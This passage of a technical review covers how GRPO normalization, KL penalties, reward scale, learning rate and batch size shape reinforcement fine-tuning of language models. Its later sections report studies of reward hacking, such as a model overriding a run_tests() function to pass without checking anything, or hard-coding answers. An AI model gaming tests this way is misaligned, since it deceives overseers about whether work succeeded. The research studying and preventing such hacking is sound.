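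The bonus for each step was λ times the change in prediction score since the previous step, with λ set to 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1. Over an episode these changes add up to the last score minus the first, so the total bonus could never exceed 0.1, which looks harmless because it is a hundredth of the reward for success.

It was not harmless in groups where every attempt failed. There the task reward is the same for all rollouts, and the subtraction of the mean removes it. What remains is the bonus, plus a small penalty for invalid actions. Write sᵢ for the summed changes in prediction score in rollout i. If the bonus accounts for most of the remaining variation, the advantage is approximately

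(λ·sᵢ − λ·s̄) / (λ·σₛ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ,

where s̄ and σₛ are the mean and standard deviation of s in the group. The coefficient λ cancels just as c does, and a bonus meant as a hint becomes the entire objective for that group.

The software Wang used increases the enlargement further. It treats each step of each rollout as a separate sample and computes the mean and standard deviation over all of them, up to about 200 per group. One unusual sample among 200 can have an advantage of about 14, compared with less than 2 for one among four rollouts. Wang measured advantages with absolute values of 5 to 9.

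On ALFWorld, training ended with prediction accuracy approaching 100% and task success approaching zero. Wang calls this the dark room, after an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprise doesn't just go where nothing happens. The two larger models improved at first and then declined, never outperforming models trained without the bonus. No intervention Wang tried restored a collapsed model's performance.

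Lowering the coefficient λ didn't prevent the collapse. Wang compared values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the enlarged advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend. Task success ended at 1%, 0% and 1%. The model also collapsed in a run where λ fell gradually during training and had reached about 0.068 when performance began to decline. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of the runs without a bonus. Leaving out the groups in which every attempt failed helped only partly.

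The comparison with and without the division is the strongest evidence here, because it changes only one component. The comparison of coefficients is less conclusive on its own. The penalty for invalid actions was also 0.1 and went through the same division, so the sweep can't separate its effect from that of the bonus. Wang attributes the collapse to the bonus because runs with the penalty alone never collapsed. Once λ is so small that the penalty or δ dominates the standard deviation, the cancellation no longer holds, and reducing λ further weakens the bonus. None of the three values Wang tried was small enough to prevent the collapse.

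It also matters how long the differences last, because a bonus stops contributing to the advantages once all rollouts in a group earn the same amount. A bonus for stated confidence, which the models soon earned all the time, caused no collapse. The prediction bonus kept varying from step to step as long as the model moved through different situations, so the division kept enlarging those differences.

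### Easy prompts, hard prompts

Adam cancels a scaling factor that all prompts share, but GRPO divides by a standard deviation that differs from prompt to prompt. This changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others, and Adam does not undo that change.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation of the reward on a prompt with success rate p is √(p(1 − p)). In the simplest policy, with one adjustable score for the correct answer, the average update is proportional to p(1 − p) without dividing by this standard deviation and to √(p(1 − p)) after dividing by it. The table gives both updates relative to their values on a prompt that the model solves half the time.

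| Success rate | Update without division | Update with division |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves still count for less than the others, but the division increases their relative weight, by a factor of five in the last row. Liu and colleagues consider this reweighting a bias, which is one reason Dr. GRPO omits the division.

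Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend GRPO's normalization as a sensible choice of step size. Curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where it is high, a long step can overshoot, so a standard rule makes the step inversely proportional to the curvature. Ge and colleagues prove that for a simplified policy, the curvature of a prompt's success rate near the current parameters is at most proportional to √(p(1 − p)). GRPO divides by this quantity, so it takes longer steps on prompts where the curvature is lower.

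From this they derive a bound on how fast training converges. Division multiplies the bound by 2.5 times the average standard deviation over prompts and updates, so it gives the better guarantee when that average is below 0.4. The average can't exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only if the model solves every prompt exactly half the time, so real runs usually meet the condition. The proof assumes exact gradients, the plain update rule instead of Adam, a single correct answer per question, and prompts whose gradients don't interfere with one another. In their measurements, the last assumption held early in training but became less accurate later.

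Ge and colleagues also tested the idea with AdamW on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They compared dividing by each prompt's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation, and not dividing. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, on two sets of grade-school math problems and one set of competition math problems.

| Method | Grade school, easy | Grade school, hard | Competition, level 2 |
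|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt's own standard deviation | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| Standard deviation of the whole batch | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| No division | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

The three methods performed alike for the first 100 rounds of training. A gap opened between them over the next 200, as some prompts became easy while others stayed hard, and then stopped widening. With a seven-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training problems, the methods showed no such gap and ended at 85.9%, 85.4% and 86.1%. Few of that model's prompts still had both right and wrong answers, and these had similar success rates, so there was little to reweight.

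The reweighting in these experiments is mild even where it helps. With eight rollouts and a reward of 0 or 1, a group that contains both right and wrong answers has between one and seven correct. The standard deviation of its rewards is therefore between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the weight of one such prompt relative to another by a factor of at most 1.5. The larger factors in the theory can't occur, because a prompt with a success rate of 1% usually produces eight wrong answers and therefore no update.

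Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, make the case against the division, and their concern is noise. In tasks with an element of chance, two equally good attempts can earn different rewards. If every attempt at a prompt has about the same real merit, most of the variation in reward is noise, and the division enlarges it. They prove that the mean squared error of a prompt's estimated gradient is at least

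(1/G) · (noise variance / reward variance) · S,

where S is the average squared length of ∇ log π. For the same amount of noise, a prompt with a reward variance of 0.01 has an error floor 25 times as high as one with a variance of 0.25.

The bound is correct, but dividing a prompt's advantages by a number doesn't make the estimate for that prompt less reliable, because it scales the useful signal and the noise by the same factor. The harm arises when the trainer averages over prompts and those with little signal take up a larger share of the batch. If a program checks the answers and makes no random errors, the noise variance is zero and so is the bound. Ge and colleagues used mathematics problems of this kind, so the two results don't contradict each other.

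Experiments by Wang and colleagues support the view that models learn less from prompts whose rewards vary little. The team trained three-billion-parameter models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using only a quarter of the prompts at each update. The success rate was 21.1% when they used the quarter with the highest reward variance and 11.0% when they used the quarter with the lowest. Dropping low-variance prompts from ordinary GRPO raised its average over four tasks from 67.5% to 71.2%, although it lowered the result on one of them.

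However, their data don't show that removing the division helps. Without any filtering of prompts, Dr. GRPO averaged 55.8% on the same four tasks, far below GRPO. Nearly all the difference comes from FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, where Dr. GRPO reached 23.2% and GRPO 70.9%. On the other three tasks, the two were within a point of each other. Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by answer length, so even the FrozenLake result can't be attributed to dropping the standard deviation alone.

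The evidence suggests that whether it is safe to divide by a group's standard deviation depends on the kind of reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division shifts weight between prompts by a modest factor, which seems to help a little when prompts vary in difficulty. The factor can be arbitrarily large with graded rewards or small bonuses, because a group's standard deviation can then be arbitrarily close to zero. The dark room is one such case, and Wang presents it as a limit to the defense by Ge and colleagues.

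Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids the worst of the enlargement. If a batch contains one group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and another with 0.01, 0, 0 and 0, the best rollouts have advantages of about 2.27 and 0.023, so the small difference stays a hundred times smaller than the large one. In the tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method came second on all three problem sets. But the trainer still can't change the optimization pressure by scaling the rewards, because multiplying every reward by c also multiplies the batch's standard deviation by c.

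## When does the size of the reward matter after all?

The size of the reward matters when training balances it against a term that doesn't scale with it. That term is usually a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. Shrinking the rewards doesn't shrink the penalty, so the reward has less influence on the policy. This holds only if the rewards are still smaller when they are combined with the penalty, and some methods undo the scaling before then.

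### The endpoint under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of weight β, training maximizes the following quantity for each prompt:

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability π(y) must satisfy

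r(y) − β · ( log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) + ν = 0,

where the constant ν ensures that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. The endpoint is therefore the reference model reweighted by an exponential function of the reward. For any two answers a and b, Z drops out:

π(a)/π(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β ).

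Each additional β of reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to another's by e, about 2.7. Multiplying all rewards by c turns the exponent r/β into c·r/β, which is the same as dividing β by c. Cutting the rewards to a tenth therefore has the same effect as making the penalty ten times as large.

The table applies the formula to the prompt with three possible answers. The second column gives the factor c that would produce the same endpoint with β fixed at 0.1.

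| β | Same as c = | Good answers | Exploits | Failures | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 34% | 2% | 64% | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 82% | 12% | 6% | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 72% | 28% | 0.1% | 1.88 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 26% | 74% | under 0.1% | 3.27 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.1% | 99.9% | under 0.1% | 4.60 |

In this setting, unlike the earlier ones, cutting the rewards helps. At β = 0.1, halving them reduces exploits from 28% to 12% and increases the share of good answers. Cutting them to a tenth is too much, because the policy then still fails on most attempts. The share of good answers peaks at about 83% when β is near 0.17.

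Exploits become more likely than good answers when β is less than the difference in reward divided by the logarithm of the good answer's probability over the exploit's, both under the reference model. In the example, this threshold is 0.2/log(19), or about 0.068. If the reference model produced the exploit only once in a million attempts, the threshold would be about 0.016. The same penalty therefore suppresses a rare exploit more effectively than a common one.

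### Five cases

This endpoint assumes that training maximizes the penalized reward. In practice, the effect of c depends on where the program adds the penalty, how it normalizes the advantages and which optimizer it uses. Let g be the reward's gradient at c = 1 and h the gradient of the KL divergence.

Without a penalty, and with advantages that are only centered on the group mean, the plain update rule moves the parameters by η·c·g, so scaling the rewards by c has the same effect as scaling the learning rate by c. With small steps, cutting the rewards to a tenth means that the policy needs ten times as many updates to reach the same endpoint. Fontana and colleagues proved that Adam removes this effect.

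If the KL penalty is a separate term in the training objective (usually called the loss) and the advantages are only centered, the gradient becomes

c·g − β·h = c · ( g − (β/c)·h ).

Adam cancels the factor in front of the bracket but not the one inside, so reward size matters again. The first update is still the same for every c, because training starts at the reference model, where the KL divergence is at its minimum and h is zero. Later in training, the penalty balances smaller rewards at a shorter distance from the reference model.

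GRPO in its original form also has the KL penalty in the loss, but it divides the advantages by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards. This cancels the reward's scale factor c before the penalty is applied, so scaling the rewards down changes nothing. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that GRPO behaves as if the penalty coefficient were β·σ. Subtracting β times the KL from a reward divided by σ is equivalent, up to an overall factor, to subtracting β·σ times the KL from the original reward. If the rewards shrink, σ and the effective penalty shrink with them.

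The effective penalty also shrinks as the policy settles on one kind of answer, because σ falls. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, a good one with a reward of 0.8 and an exploit with a reward of 0.81, and that the reference model writes the exploit 5% of the time. With β = 0.04, the exponential formula puts the exploit's final share at only 6.3%, because the difference in reward is small compared with β. For GRPO with large groups and no clipping, the analysis by Vojnovic and Yun gives

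p − q = √( p(1 − p) ) / β,

where p is the exploit's final share and q its share under the reference model. The difference in reward has dropped out of the equation. Its solution is p = 99.9%, and for groups of two the corresponding figure is 96%. Under GRPO, a penalty that would almost fully neutralize a small flaw in the reward therefore hardly restrains the policy at all. The constant δ would soften this result somewhat.

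The remaining option is to subtract the KL penalty from the reward before normalizing. If the reward r is scaled by c, and k is a rollout's log-ratio, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), then the penalized reward is c·r − β·k, or c · (r − (β/c)·k). Normalization removes the outer c but leaves β/c, so scaling the rewards down strengthens the penalty.

| Setting | Where c ends up | Effect of cutting rewards to a tenth |
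|---|---|---|
| No penalty, centered advantages, plain update rule | η·c | Ten times slower, same endpoint |
| No penalty, Adam | Cancels | None |
| KL in the loss, centered advantages, Adam | β/c | Like a tenfold β |
| KL in the loss, fully normalized advantages | Cancels | None |
| KL inside the reward, then normalization | β/c | Like a tenfold β |

The last setting is risky when rewards are normalized within each group. If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, only the KL penalty varies between them, and normalization cancels β as it did the bonus coefficient in Wang's dark room. Such a group pushes the policy toward the reference model at full strength, however small β is. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this setting to train models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics, and all three runs collapsed. Runs with the penalty in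 the loss, or with no penalty, did not collapse.

The group normalization seems to cause the problem, since including the KL penalty in the reward can work without that normalization. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, using a method that subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Training was stable with the log-ratio penalty included in the reward.

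Shah and colleagues also describe a KL penalty that has no effect on average. Differentiating the plain log-ratio in the loss gives ∇ log π, which averages to zero over the policy's own answers. Raising β then adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference model, and training became unstable in their experiments. GRPO avoids this with a different KL estimate that does pull the policy back. The gradient of that estimate is not exactly the gradient of the KL divergence, so GRPO's endpoint differs from the exponential formula even apart from the normalization.

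### Several rewards at once

Rewards can also compete with one another. Trainers often add up several, such as one for correctness and one for brevity, each with its own weight:

r = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂.

Multiplying both weights by c has the same effect as multiplying a single reward by c, so the cases above apply. Multiplying only one weight changes their ratio, which normalizing the sum cannot undo.

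A reward influences the advantages only to the extent that it varies within the group, so the ratio of the weights doesn't by itself determine how much each reward matters. *Decomposer* (2026), a study of translating symbolic music into programs, warns that a high-variance reward can dominate the sum even when other rewards have substantial weight.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems with two rewards, 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often the model exceeded the limit. On competition problems, overlong answers became clearly more common only at a weight of 0.25.

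Normalization partly explains this insensitivity. If every answer in a group is correct, or every answer is wrong, only the length reward varies, and GRPO's normalization cancels its weight. But Liu and colleagues saw the same insensitivity with their method, GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately and applies the weights afterwards. In GDPO, a lower length weight reduces the influence of groups where only length varies. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns to control length first at almost any weight, because length is much easier to control than correctness.

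Changing the rule for earning the length reward worked better than changing its size. When only correct answers could earn it, GDPO's accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under this rule, lowering the reward's weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as expected.

In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, dividing by the standard deviation helped a model learn from a small reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained to call software tools, with a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. After ordinary GRPO, it used the correct format in 76% of its answers, compared with 0% without the division, averaged over five runs. This may be because the division gives the format reward full strength in groups where all answers have the same correctness score. Without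 the division, the much larger correctness scores may dominate the batch.

### A reward that barely separates the answers

Even a single reward can be effectively too small for training if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this by the reward variance, the average squared difference between an answer's reward and the policy's mean reward for that prompt. On the example prompt, this variance is 0.105 at the start of training. A low variance makes the objective flat, meaning no small change in the parameters raises the average reward by much.

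Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. The proof assumes exact gradients and the plain update rule with very small steps. Multiplying rewards by c multiplies V by c², so cutting rewards to a tenth raises this minimum time by a factor of about 4.6. Without a penalty, training under that rule slows tenfold, which is consistent with the theorem's lower limit.

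Their experiments show that accuracy doesn't make up for low variance. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, all scaled to the same range, and used another reward model's scores as the true reward. One of the training rewards ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them scores that were close together, with a variance of 0.11. The true reward rose more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models, whose variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy reward even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the proxies' advantage can disappear, because the true reward levels off sooner with them and may fall through reward hacking.

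Those runs subtracted a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation, and GRPO's division changes the conclusion. If a reward model ranks answers well but compresses their differences by the same factor, the division restores them, and the compression does no harm until δ becomes important. With rewards of 0 and 1, Yao and colleagues show that GRPO in effect maximizes 2·arcsin(√p) for each prompt, where p is the success rate. Its slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. The division doesn't strengthen a KL penalty in the loss, so the reward counts about five times as heavily against the penalty at 1% as at 50%.

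The division can't help when good answers are so rare that most groups contain only failures, or when the small differences are mostly noise. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also held in GRPO runs. The reward models in those runs were publicly available and differed in much more than the size of their rewards, so the result is compatible with the division cancelling out reward size.

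### How much does the penalty protect?

If the reward has a fixed range R, the exponential formula implies that training can change the ratio of two answers' probabilities by a factor of at most exp(R/β). For a range of 1, that factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.04 it is about 72 billion, which leaves room for almost any exploit the policy could find in training. In a UK AI Security Institute study, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found that models learned reward hacking both with and without a KL penalty.

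Even a weak penalty can prevent complete collapse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes checkers that make mistakes, including some that reward bad answers more often than good ones. Training with such a checker eventually eliminates good answers if there is no penalty. A small penalty of strength β preserves a share of good answers of about (β/κ) · log(κ/β), where κ measures how strongly the checker favors bad answers. If β is a hundredth of κ, this share is about 5%.

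The upper bound exp(R/β) doesn't exist when the reward has no maximum. The exponential formula shows why a penalty fails against the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues analyze in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Z is the sum over all answers of each answer's probability times exp(r/β). If the probability of high rewards falls more slowly than exponentially, this sum is infinite however large the penalty coefficient β is, so there is no finite endpoint.

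The result doesn't apply to rewards with a fixed maximum, or to learned reward models without heavy-tailed errors. It also concerns only which policies exist. Training might never find the extreme answers, because a policy learns only from answers it samples. For bounded rewards, the more practical danger is that β is too small for the size of the reward.

A weak penalty also does little to keep the policy's answers varied. If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential formula leaves the ratio of their probabilities as it was in the reference model, so an approach that the reference model preferred stays dominant. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a weak penalty and equal rewards, the endpoint tends to concentrate on a single group of high-reward answers. *Binary Rewards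 and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a further loss of variety when the network can't represent the ideal endpoint exactly, because a small β then drives the policy toward the concentrated distributions that it can represent.

### Which recipes keep the penalty?

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to use a KL penalty. Of the ten GRPO-style methods that Fontana and colleagues compare, four have a KL term in their formulas: CPPO, Dr. GRPO, and the versions of GRPO for DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. DAPO, GSPO, GPG, CISPO and GCPO have none, and GTPO uses a term based on entropy instead.

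Where the penalty remains, its coefficient is usually small. Vojnovic and Yun report that the default in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, was 0.04 in early 2025, the same value as in *DeepSeekMath*. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used 0.001 for GRPO on grade-school mathematics, as DeepSeek had for R1-Zero. For small models trained from scratch, it used 0.04 but measured the distance from the policy that had generated the rollouts, because there was no reference model. Without that penalty, GRPO's errors increased during training on tasks with rare rewards.

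The evidence on whether the penalty improves results is mixed. Yao and colleagues measured the share of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. Adding the penalty to the loss raised this share from 29% to 47% for the model with four billion parameters, but made no clear difference for the one with 30 billion (53% without the penalty, 51% with it). Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like stopping earlier as a protection against overoptimization.

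The published coefficients are also hard to compare, because the same β can have different effects in different methods. On the example prompt, the rewards initially have a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a coefficient of 0.04 in GRPO corresponds to about 0.013 in a method that only centers the advantages. The gap widens as the policy's rewards become more uniform.

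## How far do the number of updates and the learning rate move the model?

When the KL penalty is weak or absent, how far the policy moves depends mainly on the number and size of the updates. With Adam, each update changes every parameter by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the rewards.

The total after N updates depends on whether the steps agree. If they all point the same way, the parameter moves by N·η. If their directions are random, most of them cancel, and the typical distance is only √N·η, just as the lead in a coin-tossing game is typically about √N after N tosses. For 200 updates at a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, this gives

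- 200 × 7 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.014 if the steps agree
- √200 × 7 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.001 if they are random.

Many trainers also lower the learning rate during the run. A cosine schedule, which lowers it to zero along half a cosine wave, halves the larger figure to about 0.007 and reduces the smaller one to about 0.0006.

Real gradients combine a steady part with noise. If the steady part is a fraction f of the gradient's typical size, then over N updates at learning rate η it moves the parameter by f·N·η, while the noise moves it by about √N·η. The two movements are equal after 1/f² updates, which is 400 updates for f = 1/20.

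In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely each new gradient's direction matches Adam's running average of earlier gradients. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.997 in supervised training and −0.007 in reinforcement fine-tuning. A single reinforcement update is therefore almost entirely noise, and over a short run √N·η is the better estimate of how far most parameters move.

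### Why parameter distance is a rough guide

The same movement in parameters can change behavior a lot or hardly at all. Mukherjee and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics, once with AdamW and once with the plain update rule at a much higher learning rate. AdamW changed about 9% of the parameters by more than 10⁻⁵, and the plain rule changed about 0.01% by that much, but the two models averaged almost the same score on six tests, 55.6% and 55.8%. Conversely, Zhao and colleagues found a larger KL divergence with no more movement in the parameters.

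Learning rates are especially hard to compare between full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with

W + (α/r) · B · A.

The rank r is the narrow dimension of A and B, and α is a fixed scale. Training changes only A and B. With the usual initialization, B starts at zero and A at small random values. Adam moves each entry of B by about η, but the model's output depends on the product of B and A.

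For a matrix with 2,560 inputs and both r and α set to 32, the entries of A start at a typical size of about 0.011. The first update therefore changes a typical entry of the product by about √32 × 0.011 × η, or 0.06·η. At η = 7 × 10⁻⁵, the change is 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the range Lambert gives for PPO. A learning rate that looks more than ten times too high may therefore be ordinary for an adapter. This estimate holds only at the start, because later updates also change A and B is no longer zero.

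When a trainer uses the same learning rate for both methods, LoRA can change the weights less than full fine-tuning does. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for all its GRPO runs, which use full fine-tuning for the smaller models and LoRA of rank 128 for the larger ones. By the same estimate, the first update in the LoRA runs changed the weights only about a tenth as much as in the full fine-tuning runs.

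### Batch size and reuse change the number of updates

The number of updates follows from three other settings:

updates = rollouts × passes / batch size.

A trainer who collects 1,024 rollouts, splits them into four batches and makes four passes over them gets 16 updates from each round of sampling. A trainer who uses all 1,024 rollouts once, in a single batch, gets one. Both might describe their runs as 200 steps long, but the first run makes 3,200 updates and the second makes 200. At the same learning rate, the first run moves the parameters four times as far if the updates point in random directions, and up to 16 times as far if they point in the same direction. Reusing rollouts also makes the updates more likely to point in similar directions, since a second pass over the same rollouts repeats much of the first pass's noise.

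Repeating prompts has a related effect even when the rollouts are fresh. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes runs on a random fifth of the training prompts, with every other setting unchanged. Training reward rose faster than with the full set, both with an automatic check and with an AI judge that the policy could learn to fool. But accuracy on held-out problems was lower.

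Larger batches give less noisy gradient estimates, which allows larger steps. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent Hunyuan (2026) tested raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so that quadrupling the rollouts per update doubled the learning rate.

The rule follows from the two kinds of movement. Multiply the batch size by k and keep the total number of rollouts fixed, so that the number of updates falls to N/k. Averaging over k times as many rollouts reduces the noise by a factor of √k, and because Adam divides by a typical size that is mostly noise, the steady fraction f grows by √k. With the learning rate also multiplied by √k, the movements become

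- steady: (f·√k) · (N/k) · (η·√k) = f·N·η
- random: √(N/k) · (η·√k) = √N·η.

Both are the same as before. If the trainer doesn't change the learning rate, the steady movement falls by a factor of √k, so doubling the batch should require about 41% more rollouts to move the model the same distance.

Li, Wang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 4,853 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem and one update per batch. The table gives the number of updates and rollouts needed to reach about 77% on two competition sets.

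| Prompts per update | Learning rate | Updates | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 200 | 102,400 |
| 128 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 120 | 122,880 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 60 | 122,880 |
| 512 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 122,880 |
| 1,024 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 15 | 122,880 |
| 2,048 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 12 | 196,608 |
| 4,096 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 196,608 |
| 256, rate not raised | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 204,800 |

The accuracy curves for 64 to 1,024 prompts nearly coincided when plotted against the number of rollouts. The product of the number of updates and the learning rate, N·η, would be a poor guide here because it falls from 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ at 128 prompts to 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ at 1,024, while √N·η stays at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

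Doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without raising the learning rate increased the rollouts needed by 67%. The team tested the model only at intervals, so the true increase could be nearer 50%, still above the 41% the simple calculation predicts.

The rule stopped working at 2,048 prompts, probably because adding rollouts improves the steps little once a batch has averaged out most of the noise. Up to 1,024 prompts, the length of the gradient shrank almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, as it should when noise dominates. Between 2,048 and 4,096 prompts, it shrank only to 82% of its former length, whereas pure noise would have given 71%.

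Runs with 16 rollouts per problem and half as many problems gave similar curves, so the relevant batch size is the total number of rollouts. In PPO runs on an internal Tencent model, the curves coincided from 256 to 2,048 rollouts per update and diverged at 4,096. None of these experiments reused rollouts, so they don't show whether the rule holds when training makes several passes over the same rollouts.

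### How soon does reward hacking begin?

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, built a programming task with a loophole and trained Qwen3-4B on it. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model writes its own run_tests(), that function replaces the real one, and the answer earns the full reward even if the function checks nothing. Before training, the model exploited this loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its answers.

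The run used the settings from the example above (200 updates at a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ with LoRA) and 256 rollouts per update. In every run without a countermeasure, hacking answers outnumbered correct ones within about 80 to 100 updates. After training, the model exploited the loophole in 79% of its answers to new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but still replaced the test function.

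Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) extended this task in *SimHack* to 325 GRPO runs with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In 305 of them, the loophole was the replaceable test function. In the other 20, the model could pass by hard-coding the answers to examples shown in the prompt. They define the onset of hacking as the first update at which at least half of the rollouts hack. This threshold is stricter than the one Wong and colleagues used whenever many answers are wrong. They then fitted a simulator to a few runs and used it to predict the onset under other settings.

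Runs at the lower of two learning rates apparently never reached the onset of hacking. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva ran eight training recipes ten times each with the larger model, seven at a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ and one at 3 × 10⁻⁵. For the recipe with the lower rate, the error in predicting onset is exactly zero, both for the simulator and when five of the real runs are used to predict the other five. A run that never reaches onset is counted as reaching it at its last update, so the zero errors imply that all ten runs at the lower rate ended with hacking in fewer than half of their rollouts. The seven recipes with the higher rate all have nonzero errors, whatever their prompt order.

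The slower runs may have ended too soon for hacking to appear, so they don't show whether a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ prevents hacking or only delays it. The larger model's runs averaged 193 updates, with a cosine schedule. Over a run of that length, the slower recipe's learning rates add up to about 0.003. The faster recipes pass that sum at around update 50, before the hacking that Wong and colleagues saw at updates 80 to 100.

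The onset came earlier with more rollouts per prompt. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva attribute this to larger batches being more likely to include the exploit while it is still rare. If 0.09% of rollouts contain the exploit, it appears in about 21% of batches of 256 and 60% of batches of 1,024. The Tencent results suggest another reason. The larger batches had less noise at the same learning rate, so each update should have moved the policy further in the direction of the reward. The onset is also measured in updates, and each update with 64 rollouts per prompt uses four times as many rollouts as one with 16.

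Prompt order affected the onset even though it changes neither the number of updates nor the learning rate. Presenting easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders, possibly because the hard problems, where few correct answers compete with the exploit, then come last. Four orders that the researchers designed and selected with the simulator delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orders.

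*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) provides more direct evidence that competition from correct answers affects whether and when a model switches to hacking. Wu and Tang used the same learning rate, number of updates and batch size as Wong and colleagues, but trained two other models and gave them write access to the tests. Successful hacking took over from about update 25. When the problems were easier, one of the two models kept solving them and never switched to hacking. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, and the switch came sooner when the limit was lower.

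Learning can be much slower with other models and tasks. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models trained on about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The Wong runs cover only one model and one task, so their 80 to 100 updates can't be treated as a general limit.

### When the learning rate changes the result

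A higher learning rate can also change which policy training produces, as well as how quickly it gets there. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on single-digit multiplication. Their checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong.

They then made 400 Adam updates at each of five learning rates. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer on each problem, the three lowest rates reduced the wrong share in all ten repetitions, and the two highest raised it in all ten. When it accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the wrong share rose on average by 3 percentage points at a rate of 0.001 and by 60 points at 0.003, although both rates brought the reward close to its maximum.

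The accepted wrong answer earned the same reward as the right one, so every mixture of the two was optimal, and the step size helped determine which one training reached. Programming tasks also have many optimal policies when an exploit earns the same full reward as a correct solution. For the learning rate to affect only the speed of training, the steps must be small and the reward must have a single best policy. The experiment used a tiny network and far higher learning rates than those used for language models, so it shows that the effect exists but not how large it is in practice.

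### Stopping early

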